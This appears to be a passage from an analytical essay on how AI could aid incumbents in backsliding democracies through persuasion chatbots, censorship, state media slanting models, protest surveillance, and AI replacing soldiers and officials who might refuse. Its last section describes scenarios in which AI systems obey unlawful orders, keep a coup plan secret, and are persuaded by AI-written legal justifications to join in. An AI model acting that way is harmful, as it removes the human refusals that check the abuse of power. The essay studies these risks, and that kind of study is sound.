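*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test of AI persuasion so far. Models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two rounds, who included debaters and members of the public, was more persuasive than the AI.

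The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. How much of what participants heard was false also had almost no bearing on whether they felt lied to, so a challenger can't count on voters to notice that it has the truth on its side.

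When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An incumbent would therefore have to keep voters talking to the AI or reach them shortly before they vote.

Changing an opinion may not change what a person does. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked almost 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, but the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed, while signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. This suggests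 that AI might help campaigns get supporters to vote as well as convert opponents. But signing an online petition takes much less effort than voting, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments AI had small and inconsistent effects on how likely people said they were to vote.

### From a conversation to an election

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and most were paid. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain listed this self-selection among the limits of the *Nature* experiment. Voters in a campaign can ignore a party's chatbot, and those who talk to it also hear from friends, journalists and the other side. Chen, Kalla and colleagues separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and experiments like these measure only acceptance. Including the cost of getting people's attention, the team estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded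 American voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. They also judged that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand.

Nawrocki won Poland's 2025 runoff by 1.8 points, so 0.9 percent of voters switching from him to his opponent would have produced a tie. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the share of people who said they would vote for a given candidate in a runoff was 11 to 13 points higher among those who talked to a chatbot supporting that candidate than among those who talked to one supporting the rival. Each chatbot accounts for about half of that gap, so for every 100 people it talked to, about six more would vote for its candidate instead of the rival. If people vote as they told the researchers they would, the other side has no chatbot, and turnout does not change, then the lead changes by twice the share of voters reached, times 6 percent, times the share of the effect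 that lasts until election day. The effect is doubled because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

The table applies the same effect to two other elections. It shows what share of all voters the losing side would have needed to reach with a full conversation to tie. The last column assumes the conversations took place a month before the vote and that 40 percent of the effect remained, as in the *Science* study.

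| Election | Winner's lead (points) | Switchers needed | Reach needed on election eve | Reach needed a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2025 runoff | 1.8 | 0.9% | 15% | 38% |
| Brazil, 2026 runoff | 3.6 | 1.8% | 30% | 75% |
| Hungary, 2026 party lists | 14.6 | 7.3% | Impossible | Impossible |

In Poland, 15 percent was about three million people. A chatbot that reached only 1 percent of voters on the last day would have moved the lead by about a tenth of a point, which could decide an exceptionally close contest but would not have decided Poland's. In Hungary, Fidesz would have trailed even if every voter had talked to its chatbot. Even with a future system that was twice as persuasive and whose effect did not fade, Fidesz would have needed long conversations with about 60 percent of the electorate.

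The opposition can use the same tools. If both sides have equally good chatbots and reach equally many voters, the effects roughly cancel out. An incumbent gains an advantage only by reaching more people, having a better system, or stopping the opposition from using one. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that persuasion alone could make elections unwinnable for the opposition. But it could turn a narrow defeat into a narrow victory, which matters in elections as close as Brazil's in 2022, when the incumbent lost by 1.8 points.

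The estimate would be different if the government did not have to attract people to a campaign chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose assistants every week, and some of them ask about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build these systems could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government that owned or could threaten such a company might get the same power. It would reach the assistant's existing users from the start, and it could repeat its message often enough to make up for the effect fading over time. Chen, Kalla and Le warn of a similar danger if someone hostile gained control of assistants that voters treat as authorities. None of these experiments tested an assistant that quietly slants its everyday answers, which might have a much smaller effect per conversation than an open attempt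 to persuade.

Telling voters that they are dealing with AI would probably not make it much less persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Brazil's requirement to label AI-made campaign material may stop people from mistaking a fake for a real recording, but it is a weak defence against a good argument or a bad one that cites many figures.

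### Cheaper censorship and imitation news

Persuasion also depends on what else people can read. A censor has to decide which of millions of posts to suppress. Keyword filters are cheap, but they miss irony and coded language and delete harmless posts that contain a banned word. Human reviewers understand context, but they are slow and have to be paid. A language model can judge a whole post against an instruction in ordinary language, such as "flag complaints about corrupt local officials", and the censor can change the policy by rewriting the instruction.

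Some evidence suggests that AI censorship has begun. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, built to help a language model flag sensitive material, including political satire and complaints about corruption. The leak did not establish who built the system or how widely it was used.

China already controlled its platforms, however. The governments of Poland and Hungary captured broadcasters and newspapers but did not delete citizens' posts on a large scale, and the main social networks belonged to American companies. Automated censorship would have been little use to them until they controlled those platforms. Taking control would have been a visible step that courts, companies and voters could have resisted. Once a government has that control, though, AI removes much of the remaining expense of censorship.

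Propagandists can imitate news without controlling a platform or buying real newspapers, since a language model can fill an invented newspaper with rewritten articles for very little money. In *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Clemson University studied DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as a Washington news outlet. Its output more than doubled after it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles in September 2023. Americans who read samples found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

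Publishing many articles did not guarantee readers. The site's best-known false story, that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with aid money, spread widely because American politicians repeated it. Most covert campaigns get no such help. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models, and rated each on a six-point scale for how far its material spread beyond its own accounts. None scored above two. However, OpenAI has an interest in playing down the harm its products do, and the models involved are old. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations now also hold two-way text conversations with members of the public, which the experiments suggest would be more persuasive than articles. But an incumbent has less need for a covert operation at home, because state television and government billboards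 already reach most of the country.

### State media inside the models

Captured media can also influence what chatbots say, even when a foreign company runs them. Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web. State outlets publish a great deal, repeat the same official wording and seldom charge for access. In a country with few independent outlets, state media's articles can make up much of what a model learns about the government in the national language.

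*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this influence. The researchers looked for state-coordinated media in openly available training data, trained models on such material to see how their answers changed, audited commercial systems, and finally compared countries. Models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues note that this comparison is only correlational. Languages also differ in how people write about their leaders, and a popular government would attract favourable text without any censorship. The training experiments are better evidence of cause because the researchers controlled the training data.

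The study did not measure whether slanted answers change votes. It does identify a way an incumbent could influence an assistant without owning it or threatening its maker, and Waight and colleagues conclude that states now have more reason to control their media in the hope of shaping models' output. Hungary under Orbán would have been a plausible target because few people outside the country write in Hungarian and pro-government outlets dominated its traditional media. Such influence might also outlast the government. A new majority can replace the management of state television in a month, but sixteen years of pro-government articles stay on the web and could keep influencing models unless developers choose to give them less weight.

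### Incumbents or challengers

The case that AI mainly helps incumbents rests on their resources, which include public money, broadcasters and the regulators who decide what campaigns may do. Incumbents can also press a technology company to cooperate, or favour a domestic one that will, and they may get the best systems first. In a *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that further training after a model's initial training improved persuasion more than a tenfold increase in computing power would. They warned that powerful actors with privileged access to such training could gain a substantial advantage.

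The same study also provides the best argument that AI could help challengers. Its small open model became as persuasive as a leading commercial one after extra training that a modest organisation could afford. Challengers usually lack money and staff, so a cheap substitute for canvassers, translators and video editors is worth more to them than to a government that already has all three. In Venezuela, AI newsreaders helped independent journalists keep reporting, and in Hungary the side with far more AI video lost.

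Whether AI persuasion helps the government or the opposition probably depends on who can reach voters. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that how many people see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is, and AI makes arguments cheap to produce but doesn't provide an audience. Cheap AI may narrow the funding gap where the opposition can still use the main platforms, as it could in Poland and Hungary. But if the government decides which platforms and assistants people can use, better persuasion adds to its existing advantage.

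The effect of regulating AI in elections can depend on who enforces the rules. In Brazil, an electoral court that both sides use enforces a ban on AI systems recommending candidates. A captured regulator could use the same rule to silence an assistant that criticised the government while leaving alone one that praised it.

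## AI surveillance against protest and opposition organising

An opposition that has lost access to television can still hold mass protests. Thousands of South Koreans stood outside the National Assembly while it voted down martial law, and very large crowds gathered in Warsaw before the 2023 election. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay published at Georgetown University, argues that AI will help regimes suppress such dissent by improving surveillance and automating violence. Police could find organisers before a crowd forms, and so prevent the protests that might help democracy recover.

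### The steps from a camera to an arrest

To stop a protest before it starts, police have to collect data, identify the people in it, link the records, work out who is likely to organise, and act in time. AI has changed some of these steps much more than others.

Surveillance data comes mostly from cameras, phones and payment systems, many of which cities and companies installed for other reasons. AI has made the biggest difference to identification. An officer once had to recognise a face or ask for papers, but software can now compare a face in a crowd with millions of identity photographs.

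Linking records is mainly ordinary database work. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, describes linking that doesn't require AI in China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that began operating in 2003. The system connects a population register to a list of people the police consider troublesome, and to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. When a petitioner on the list books a ticket to Beijing, it alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

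Prediction is potentially the most powerful use of AI surveillance, but it has the weakest record. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) distinguish confirming a known suspect's identity, which AI does well, from searching millions of ordinary citizens for unknown opponents, which it does much less reliably.

The last step still needs people, because officers have to make the arrest and, in most countries, a judge has to approve a longer detention. Police also rely on informers to learn what people say in private. A government can skip most of the steps if it already knows whom to watch, as Poland's did when its services used Pegasus spyware on an opposition campaign chief.

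### What facial recognition did to unrest in China

The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper used 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, which an automated database had extracted from news reports. It matched them with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between facial recognition companies and police or other security bodies.

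Local governments bought more facial recognition for security after unrest in their prefecture, the level of government below a province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. On days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people in a given place also protest. They used these conditions to predict unrest in each prefecture, then checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where police already had more facial recognition.

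A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the combination cut it by more than half, though cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which suggests the result does not simply reflect richer or better-run local governments.

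AI purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so places that bought more AI may have differed in other ways. The main estimate also narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions of the analysis. In average weather, prefectures with more AI and cameras together had more unrest, perhaps because places prone to unrest buy more of both.

Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. The results were similar for each type. The study counted incidents but did not measure their size, so it provides little evidence on whether AI can stop a rare national movement. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

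Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits went into desk jobs. The technology appears to have replaced some patrols and created work for people who could interpret its output.

### More surveillance, more political prisoners

Xu argues that better information makes a government more repressive, although in principle it could do the opposite by removing the need to arrest people on vague suspicion. A dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly discontented citizens has to buy off everyone with welfare and public services. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them costs less than buying off everyone.

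Xu tested this on the second phase of Golden Shield, which added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties in three waves, completed between 2008 and 2012. Xu found that the cameras added about 0.1 political prisoners per county per year, based on comparing changes in these counties with changes elsewhere. The average was 0.13, so the number almost doubled. Of the 4,531 known detentions in the data, 82 percent were for offences such as association, speech and spreading information, the activities from which protests grow. Counties that completed the first phase early also spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on public security, while their welfare spending grew more slowly.

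The gap in arrests had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that police may already have jailed most of the dissidents they wanted, or that citizens had learned to hide. The other counties may also have closed the gap by installing similar cameras. Facial recognition arrived late in the project, so the results mainly concern databases and cameras. They are still strong evidence that digital surveillance increases targeted arrests.

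Surveillance can also deter people whom police never arrest. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 Chinese students in which digital monitoring and human informers both discouraged civic participation. Digital monitoring did less damage than informers did to trust between people and to the regime's legitimacy, which makes it attractive to a government that wants to stay popular. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that surveillance in China increases everyday obedience, but that the effect weakens as people get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying.

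### Moscow's metro and Tehran's streets

Moscow presented Sfera, the facial recognition system in its metro, as a more modern way to pay fares, but police also used it to find protesters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites reports that by 2022 police had detained 141 residents over protests after Sfera identified them. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun. This is the closest documented case to the full sequence from camera to preventive arrest. However, the police were looking for known protesters, so Sfera did not have to predict who would organise next.

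One of those identified was Nikolay Glukhin, who had demonstrated alone in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his privacy, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court's authority.

Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said in August 2026 that facial recognition had identified more than 30,000 criminals, according to Vesti.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. The figure concerns crime in general and comes from a politician who was then leading the ruling party's election list, so it shows at most that police use the system on a large scale.

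Moscow's police also still use much cruder methods. On 4 October 2026 young opponents of the war joined an authorised Communist Party rally and chanted their own slogans. Police detained 65 people, according to organisers. A student who took part told Meduza, in *Young anti-war protesters turn a sanctioned Communist Party rally in Moscow* (2026), that an infiltrator walked among the protesters and pointed people out for arrest. A district court then jailed three participants for 10 to 15 days, The Moscow Times' Russian service reported in *В Москве арестовали еще трех задержанных* (2026).

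A month later, police drove ten vans to a park in the city centre and took away 150 to 200 people, most of them young. Meduza's *Moscow police call a weekend sweep of hundreds of young people* (2026) quotes witnesses who said police were taking "anyone and everyone". Some detainees said they were pressured to sign army contracts, so the raid may have had little to do with protest. But police who could reliably identify future organisers by computer would have less need for infiltrators and mass round-ups.

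Russia's security service, the FSB, also tries to appear all-seeing. The human rights project "Support for Political Prisoners. Memorial" examined 70 criminal cases that included FSB videos of arrests, searches or confessions, and found signs of staging in a quarter of them. The project concluded that the FSB wanted to intimidate opponents and create an atmosphere of total control, according to The Moscow Times' *ФСБ стала массово снимать постановочные видео задержаний* (2026).

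Iran's authorities responded to the 2022 "Women, Life, Freedom" protests by installing AI cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory hijab rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women kept defying the rules, and that the cameras did not prevent an uprising in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived the uprising by using live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, which would be very hard to verify. Mass killing rather than surveillance ended the protests, though the cameras could still have deterred many individual women.

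### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

Sania and colleagues compared Sfera with five other AI systems, following each from its conception to its current use.

| System | Where | Purpose | Problem the study identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading licence plates | Police gave vague reasons for searches, which made audits ineffective |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public | Operators had wide discretion and procedures varied |
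| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens more often |
| Lavender | Gaza, by Israel's military | Recommending targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each one |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Flagging people for police | It singled out Uyghurs and used arbitrary signs of criminality |
| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payment | Police used it against protesters |

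Harmful features, such as merged databases and weak oversight, appeared under both kinds of government and did not depend on highly capable AI. In Xinjiang, the authorities used advanced computer vision to help collect data, but they used simple rules to decide whom to detain. A government can therefore do serious harm without better models.

Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left the features that restrain such practices for later research, so their comparison does not show that the danger is equal everywhere. An American licence-plate network and the Xinjiang platform can both merge databases and still differ enormously in what happens to the people they flag.

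Amsterdam's system is the only one of the six that officials are known to have formally shut down, after a series of bias audits. Outside evaluators also examined the British vans, but police kept expanding their use. Audits can expose a problem, but someone with the authority to stop the system has to act on the findings.

### False alarms when organisers are rare

Every system that predicts behaviour needs a threshold for flagging someone as a risk. Anastasopoulos and Lian call choosing that threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who may resent it, while a high one misses real organisers.

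Suppose 1,000 of a country's ten million adults are likely to organise protests, which is the one-in-ten-thousand rate that Anastasopoulos and Lian use. A system that correctly classifies 99 percent of likely organisers and 99 percent of everyone else would flag 990 likely organisers. It would also flag 1 percent of the other 9,999,000 adults, or 99,990 people. About 99 in every 100 people flagged would therefore not be likely organisers.

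The table compares this result with three alternatives. The stricter threshold is assumed to catch 60 percent of organisers and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of other people. The other rows use the original accuracy.

| Method | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen all ten million adults once | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Use the stricter threshold | 600 | 9,999 | 6% |
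| Add a second check with independent errors | 980 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Screen only 20,000 past protesters, 500 of them organisers | 495 | 195 | 72% |

The results of police screening depend on the error rate and on whom police screen, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. A future AI might be able to run a second check by reading the full record of each of 100,000 people. That would help if the second check used different information from the first, but if both rely on the same misleading data, they will make many of the same mistakes.

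Narrowing the search to people who have protested before, as police did in Moscow, helps even more. Each protest gives police a better list for the next one. This method misses organisers who have never protested, who make up half of all organisers in the example.

How much a false alarm hurts a government also depends on what police do with it. Arresting 100,000 people would be a political disaster for most governments, but texting them a warning would have almost no downside. A government that mainly wants to frighten people may not mind that most recipients were harmless.

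In Gultasli's interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Anastasopoulos argues that people wrongly labelled as threats may become threats as a result. The main example is China's pandemic health code system, which assigned people a colour that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest over their savings. This caused public outrage, but it was deliberate abuse rather than a false alarm.

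Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite the abrupt end of China's lockdowns that December as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens its controls, provokes a backlash and then suddenly loosens them. But people were protesting against years of lockdowns, and the economy was under strain, so the episode is weak evidence about the effects of AI errors. In Xinjiang, arbitrary criteria helped police detain people en masse without forcing the government to retreat. False alarms seem to restrain a government only if it has reason to fear the people it wrongly accuses.

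### When citizens hide what they think

Repression can also make surveillance data misleading. Frightened people praise the government in public, so an AI system trained on what they write may miss discontent. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem" and argues that the more a government represses, the less useful information its data contain. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) explains that authoritarian governments therefore run secret opinion polls and accept petitions, to learn what people think without making it public. Local officials worsen the problem when they hide bad news from their superiors.

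This seems to contradict Xu, who argues that surveillance solves the dictator's information problem. The two arguments are compatible if they concern different kinds of data. People can fake an opinion much more easily than they can live for months without a phone, a bank card or a train ticket. Surveillance may therefore show who met whom, but not reliably how many people would join them in a crisis.

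Citizens who hide their views from the police also hide them from each other, so a ruler's ignorance of public opinion does not automatically help the opposition. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which heavy repression makes the ruler's popularity unclear to both sides. Discontent can then stay hidden until a single protest reveals it, which would surprise the government as much as anyone else.

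### Crowds that formed anyway

China's "White Paper" protests of November 2022 came as a surprise and took place despite one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems. Demonstrators in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose the lockdowns, and some also criticised the political system. Within weeks, the government had lifted its main restrictions. Police later detained or pressured some of the participants, and surveillance may have made further protests less likely.

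Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) add in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that public dissent recorded by the China Dissent Monitor has kept rising even as digital control has deepened. Many of these protests are about unpaid wages, land seizures or pollution, and some of the rise could reflect better recording. Carrozza and colleagues accept that there might have been even more dissent without surveillance, so their evidence is compatible with the reduction that Beraja and colleagues found.

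Large numbers protect protesters, as they did at Budapest Pride in 2025, where marchers defied a law that let police identify them by facial recognition. Mobilising quickly can also protect them, as it did in Seoul in 2024, when police had no time to identify organisers in advance. The most vulnerable movements are small, slow to mobilise and dependent on a few known people, and many large movements start that way.

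These cases count against the claim that surveillance makes protest impossible. But they include only protests that happened, and protests that police prevented leave much less evidence. The Chinese studies are valuable because they detect some of this prevented unrest.

### How far the evidence applies to a backsliding democracy

Nearly all the measured effects come from China, where opposition parties cannot compete and courts do not stop the police from detaining activists. Xu limits the theory's main claims to stable dictatorships. In a backsliding democracy with working courts, the same cameras would probably suppress less protest, because a judge can release a detained organiser, reporters can publicise the arrest, and voters can punish the government for it.

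Courts protect people less well against penalties that do not involve an arrest. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government identified several million Venezuelans who had supported a vote to remove him, and distributed their names through the bureaucracy in a searchable program called Maisanta. Xu cites research that found that earnings fell 5 percent among those listed as opponents, and that their employment rate fell 1.3 percentage points. Venezuela still held competitive elections at the time, and the program needed no AI. A government that used facial recognition to make a similar list of protesters could pressure teachers or public contractors without bringing anyone before a judge.

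Courts can also be slow. Glukhin waited about four years for a ruling, and the challenge to Hungary's Pride ban was still pending after a year. Meanwhile, a government can install a surveillance system under legal limits, then use it more aggressively once it has captured the courts.

Carrozza and colleagues think AI surveillance may matter most in countries that are becoming less democratic. China spent decades building its network of police, local officials and neighbourhood committees, whereas a newer autocrat can buy cameras and software as a package. Beraja and colleagues measured the effect of AI surveillance in China, but no study has yet done so in a backsliding democracy. The use of an infiltrator at the Moscow rally suggests that software cannot do everything that China's human network does.

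Surveillance equipment can outlast the government that bought it. Carrozza and colleagues warn that a facial recognition network is hard to remove once officials have connected it to national identity records. A new government may keep the network to catch criminals, and a later incumbent could then use it against protesters.

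## AI in place of soldiers, police and officials who might refuse

Facial recognition can give police the name of a protest organiser, but an officer still has to make the arrest. Nicolás Maduro had enough people willing to do such work after he lost an election, whereas Yoon Suk Yeol and Jair Bolsonaro faced officers who would not carry out their plans. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a leader do without human cooperation. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

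### The argument and its premises

The argument starts from the premise that rulers depend on people who can refuse. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about an elected leader who wants to become a dictator, and adds that workers who resist can make a coup less profitable. The refusals in South Korea and Brazil support this premise as a description of the world today, though Venezuela shows that people who could refuse often don't.

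Rulers' dependence on ordinary people may also help explain why democracy spread. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research, von Knebel (2026) writes that rulers often extended the vote because they needed large armies, taxes to pay for wars and educated workers. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. Von Knebel concludes that automating ordinary work threatens democracy more than automating armies does, partly because workers would lose bargaining power. But parties, courts and voters all have an interest in keeping the vote today, so its survival may not depend on the needs that led rulers to grant it.

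The next premise is that AI could do the work of the people who might refuse. Forethought describes systems that surpass top human experts at strategy, public administration and weapons development, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 it wrote that this was far beyond the AI of the time. Since then, AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have improved greatly, and the best can often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The premise is therefore becoming true of some office work, but AI cannot yet replace soldiers.

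A leader would need to replace only some soldiers, police and officials with AI. Forethought points out that past coups succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. It expects competition between countries to push armies towards automation even if nobody is planning a coup.

The last premise is that a leader could make such AI loyal to one person. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, because legislators and the public would press for military and government AI to follow the law. But a head of state who formally commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to demand that military AI obey presidential orders. Designers may also struggle to specify what AI should do when an order breaks the law, and a government at war may deploy it before they have done so. Forethought says that existing military AI simply follows instructions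 and leaves human operators to make sure they are legal, but these systems don't yet form a whole force that answers to one person.

If all three premises hold, a leader could use force without persuading anyone to take part, and could later replace even the supporters who had helped. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the disagreement is about whether the two premises about AI will come true. Agreement among these works is weak evidence, because O'Keefe and colleagues cite both Forethought and an earlier version of von Knebel's paper.

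Forethought also describes a slower route that needs no robots and fits backsliding better than a coup does. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, an incumbent could inspect, audit or prosecute every opponent while leaving allies alone. Replacing officials with obedient AI would be especially dangerous in bodies that are supposed to check the government, such as electoral commissions.

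Human officials also have a personal reason to obey the law, since they can go to prison or lose a lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American prison where the warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, permanently damaging his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the state has immunity and the medical staff were deceived. Admiral Almir Garnier's long prison sentence gives the next commander of Brazil's navy a strong reason to hesitate before breaking the law. A prison sentence could not deter an AI agent, although courts could still punish the person who gave it the order.

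### Ten units and one unlawful order

Replacing only some of the people who might refuse could make an unlawful order much more likely to be carried out. Suppose the order requires ten units to comply, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If AI that always obeys replaces eight of the units, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64 percent, even though the people in the other two units are no more obedient than before.

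In practice, units tend to comply together or refuse together, because their officers watch the same broadcasts, have had similar training and try to guess what other units will do. Forethought notes that soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Coups, however, often succeed by seeming inevitable, which discourages opposition.

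Suppose that half the time an order looks legitimate or unstoppable, and each unit has only a 0.02 probability of refusing. The other half of the time the order looks doubtful, and the probability is 0.38. The average is still 0.2, but all ten units now comply 41 percent of the time, and automating eight of them raises this only to 67 percent. Most of the increase comes from the doubtful orders, which people are most likely to stop. A doubtful order has less than a 1 percent chance of success with ten human units and a 38 percent chance with two.

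The calculation also assumes that every unit is essential, but a leader can often work around a few refusals. The table shows how the results change if any eight of the ten units are enough.

| Assumption | Chance of success with ten human units | With eight units automated |
|---|---|---|
| All ten needed, independent refusals | 11% | 64% |
| All ten needed, refusals depend on how the order looks | 41% | 67% |
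| Any eight enough, independent refusals | 68% | 100% |

One visible refusal can also set off others. If one of ten units would refuse on its own, a second after seeing one refusal, a third after seeing two, and so on, all ten end up refusing. If AI replaces the first unit, nobody refuses, even though the other nine have not changed. If it instead replaces the unit that was waiting for five refusals, only five units refuse. Whether automation replaces the people who would refuse first can therefore matter more than how many people it replaces.

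In Seoul, Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo says he did not repeat the order to remove legislators after subordinates told him it was impossible. The National Assembly's vote to lift martial law then gave every unit the same reason to stop at the same time. Before the impeachment votes, the intelligence official Hong Jang-won told politicians about the arrest list, which an obedient machine would not have disclosed.

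### Which refusals AI could have replaced

The table sorts refusals in South Korea and Brazil by the task each person refused to do. Several of the Korean accounts are disputed, and Hong faces charges for allegedly helping with the arrests. The last column gives a judgment about what AI can technically do, regardless of whether an army would trust it to do the task.

| Task | Who refused or resisted | Could AI do it? |
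|---|---|---|
| Let helicopters into Seoul's airspace | Col. Kim Moon-sang | Now, if the military let software give permission |
| Advise whether an order is lawful | Col. Yoon Bi-na, Lt. Col. Ryu Ga-young and other military lawyers | Now, though it would lack a lawyer's authority |
| Locate people on an arrest list | Hong Jang-won and the police chief, Cho Ji-ho | Partly now, where the state already has the data |
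| Drag legislators out of parliament | Soldiers and several of their commanders | Perhaps later, with capable robots |
| Put the army and air force behind a decree | Gen. Freire Gomes and Air Force commander Baptista | Perhaps later, if machines made up much of the force |
| Vote to end martial law or impeach the president | Members of Yoon's own party | No |
| Accept an opponent's election victory | Bolsonaro's allies in Congress and state government | No |

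Desk jobs are the easiest to replace. Kim Moon-sang delayed the helicopters, but a program set to admit all military flights would have let them in immediately. Replacing legal advisers is less straightforward. A language model can write an opinion in minutes, but the Korean lawyers' objections mattered partly because any officer who ignored them knew that a court might later ask why. A leader could still use an AI-written opinion to give hesitant officers an excuse. Forethought adds that plotters might use AI to write legal justifications that persuade other AI systems to take part.

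AI can't yet do the physical work. Robots would have to get through a building full of people blocking the way and either carry legislators out or threaten them convincingly. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it also says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks.

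Brazil's case is less clear because it depends on how autonomous weapons would receive their orders. The commanders Freire Gomes and Baptista could block Bolsonaro in 2022 because soldiers receive orders through a chain of command, and troops might not have followed a replacement appointed that week. Bolsonaro could have bypassed both men if the weapons took orders directly from him, but their refusals would have been just as effective if orders still had to go through the ordinary chain of command.

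AI could not have replaced the legislators, because the law counts a vote only when an elected person casts it. When members of Yoon's party helped to vote down martial law, their votes mattered because of who cast them. When Arthur Lira, the speaker of Brazil's lower house, accepted Lula's victory on election night, he showed Bolsonaro's supporters that one of Bolsonaro's main allies had given up. A statement written by AI would not have shown them that.

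A legislature's vote can't be automated, but it depends on guards and soldiers whose work might be automated. This weakens the protection, because force can prevent people from giving or withholding their consent. Martial law did not require the legislature's approval, so Yoon only needed to keep enough legislators out of the chamber to prevent a vote to lift it. Obedient machines at the doors could have done that.

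AI might also have helped Yoon without replacing any soldiers. The need for secrecy probably hampered his preparations. Forethought warns that a leader with exclusive access to highly capable AI could get planning help from systems that would not expose the plan. With such help, more soldiers would have reached the Assembly before the vote, though they might still have refused to use force.

### Unreliable machines, human technicians and rival suppliers

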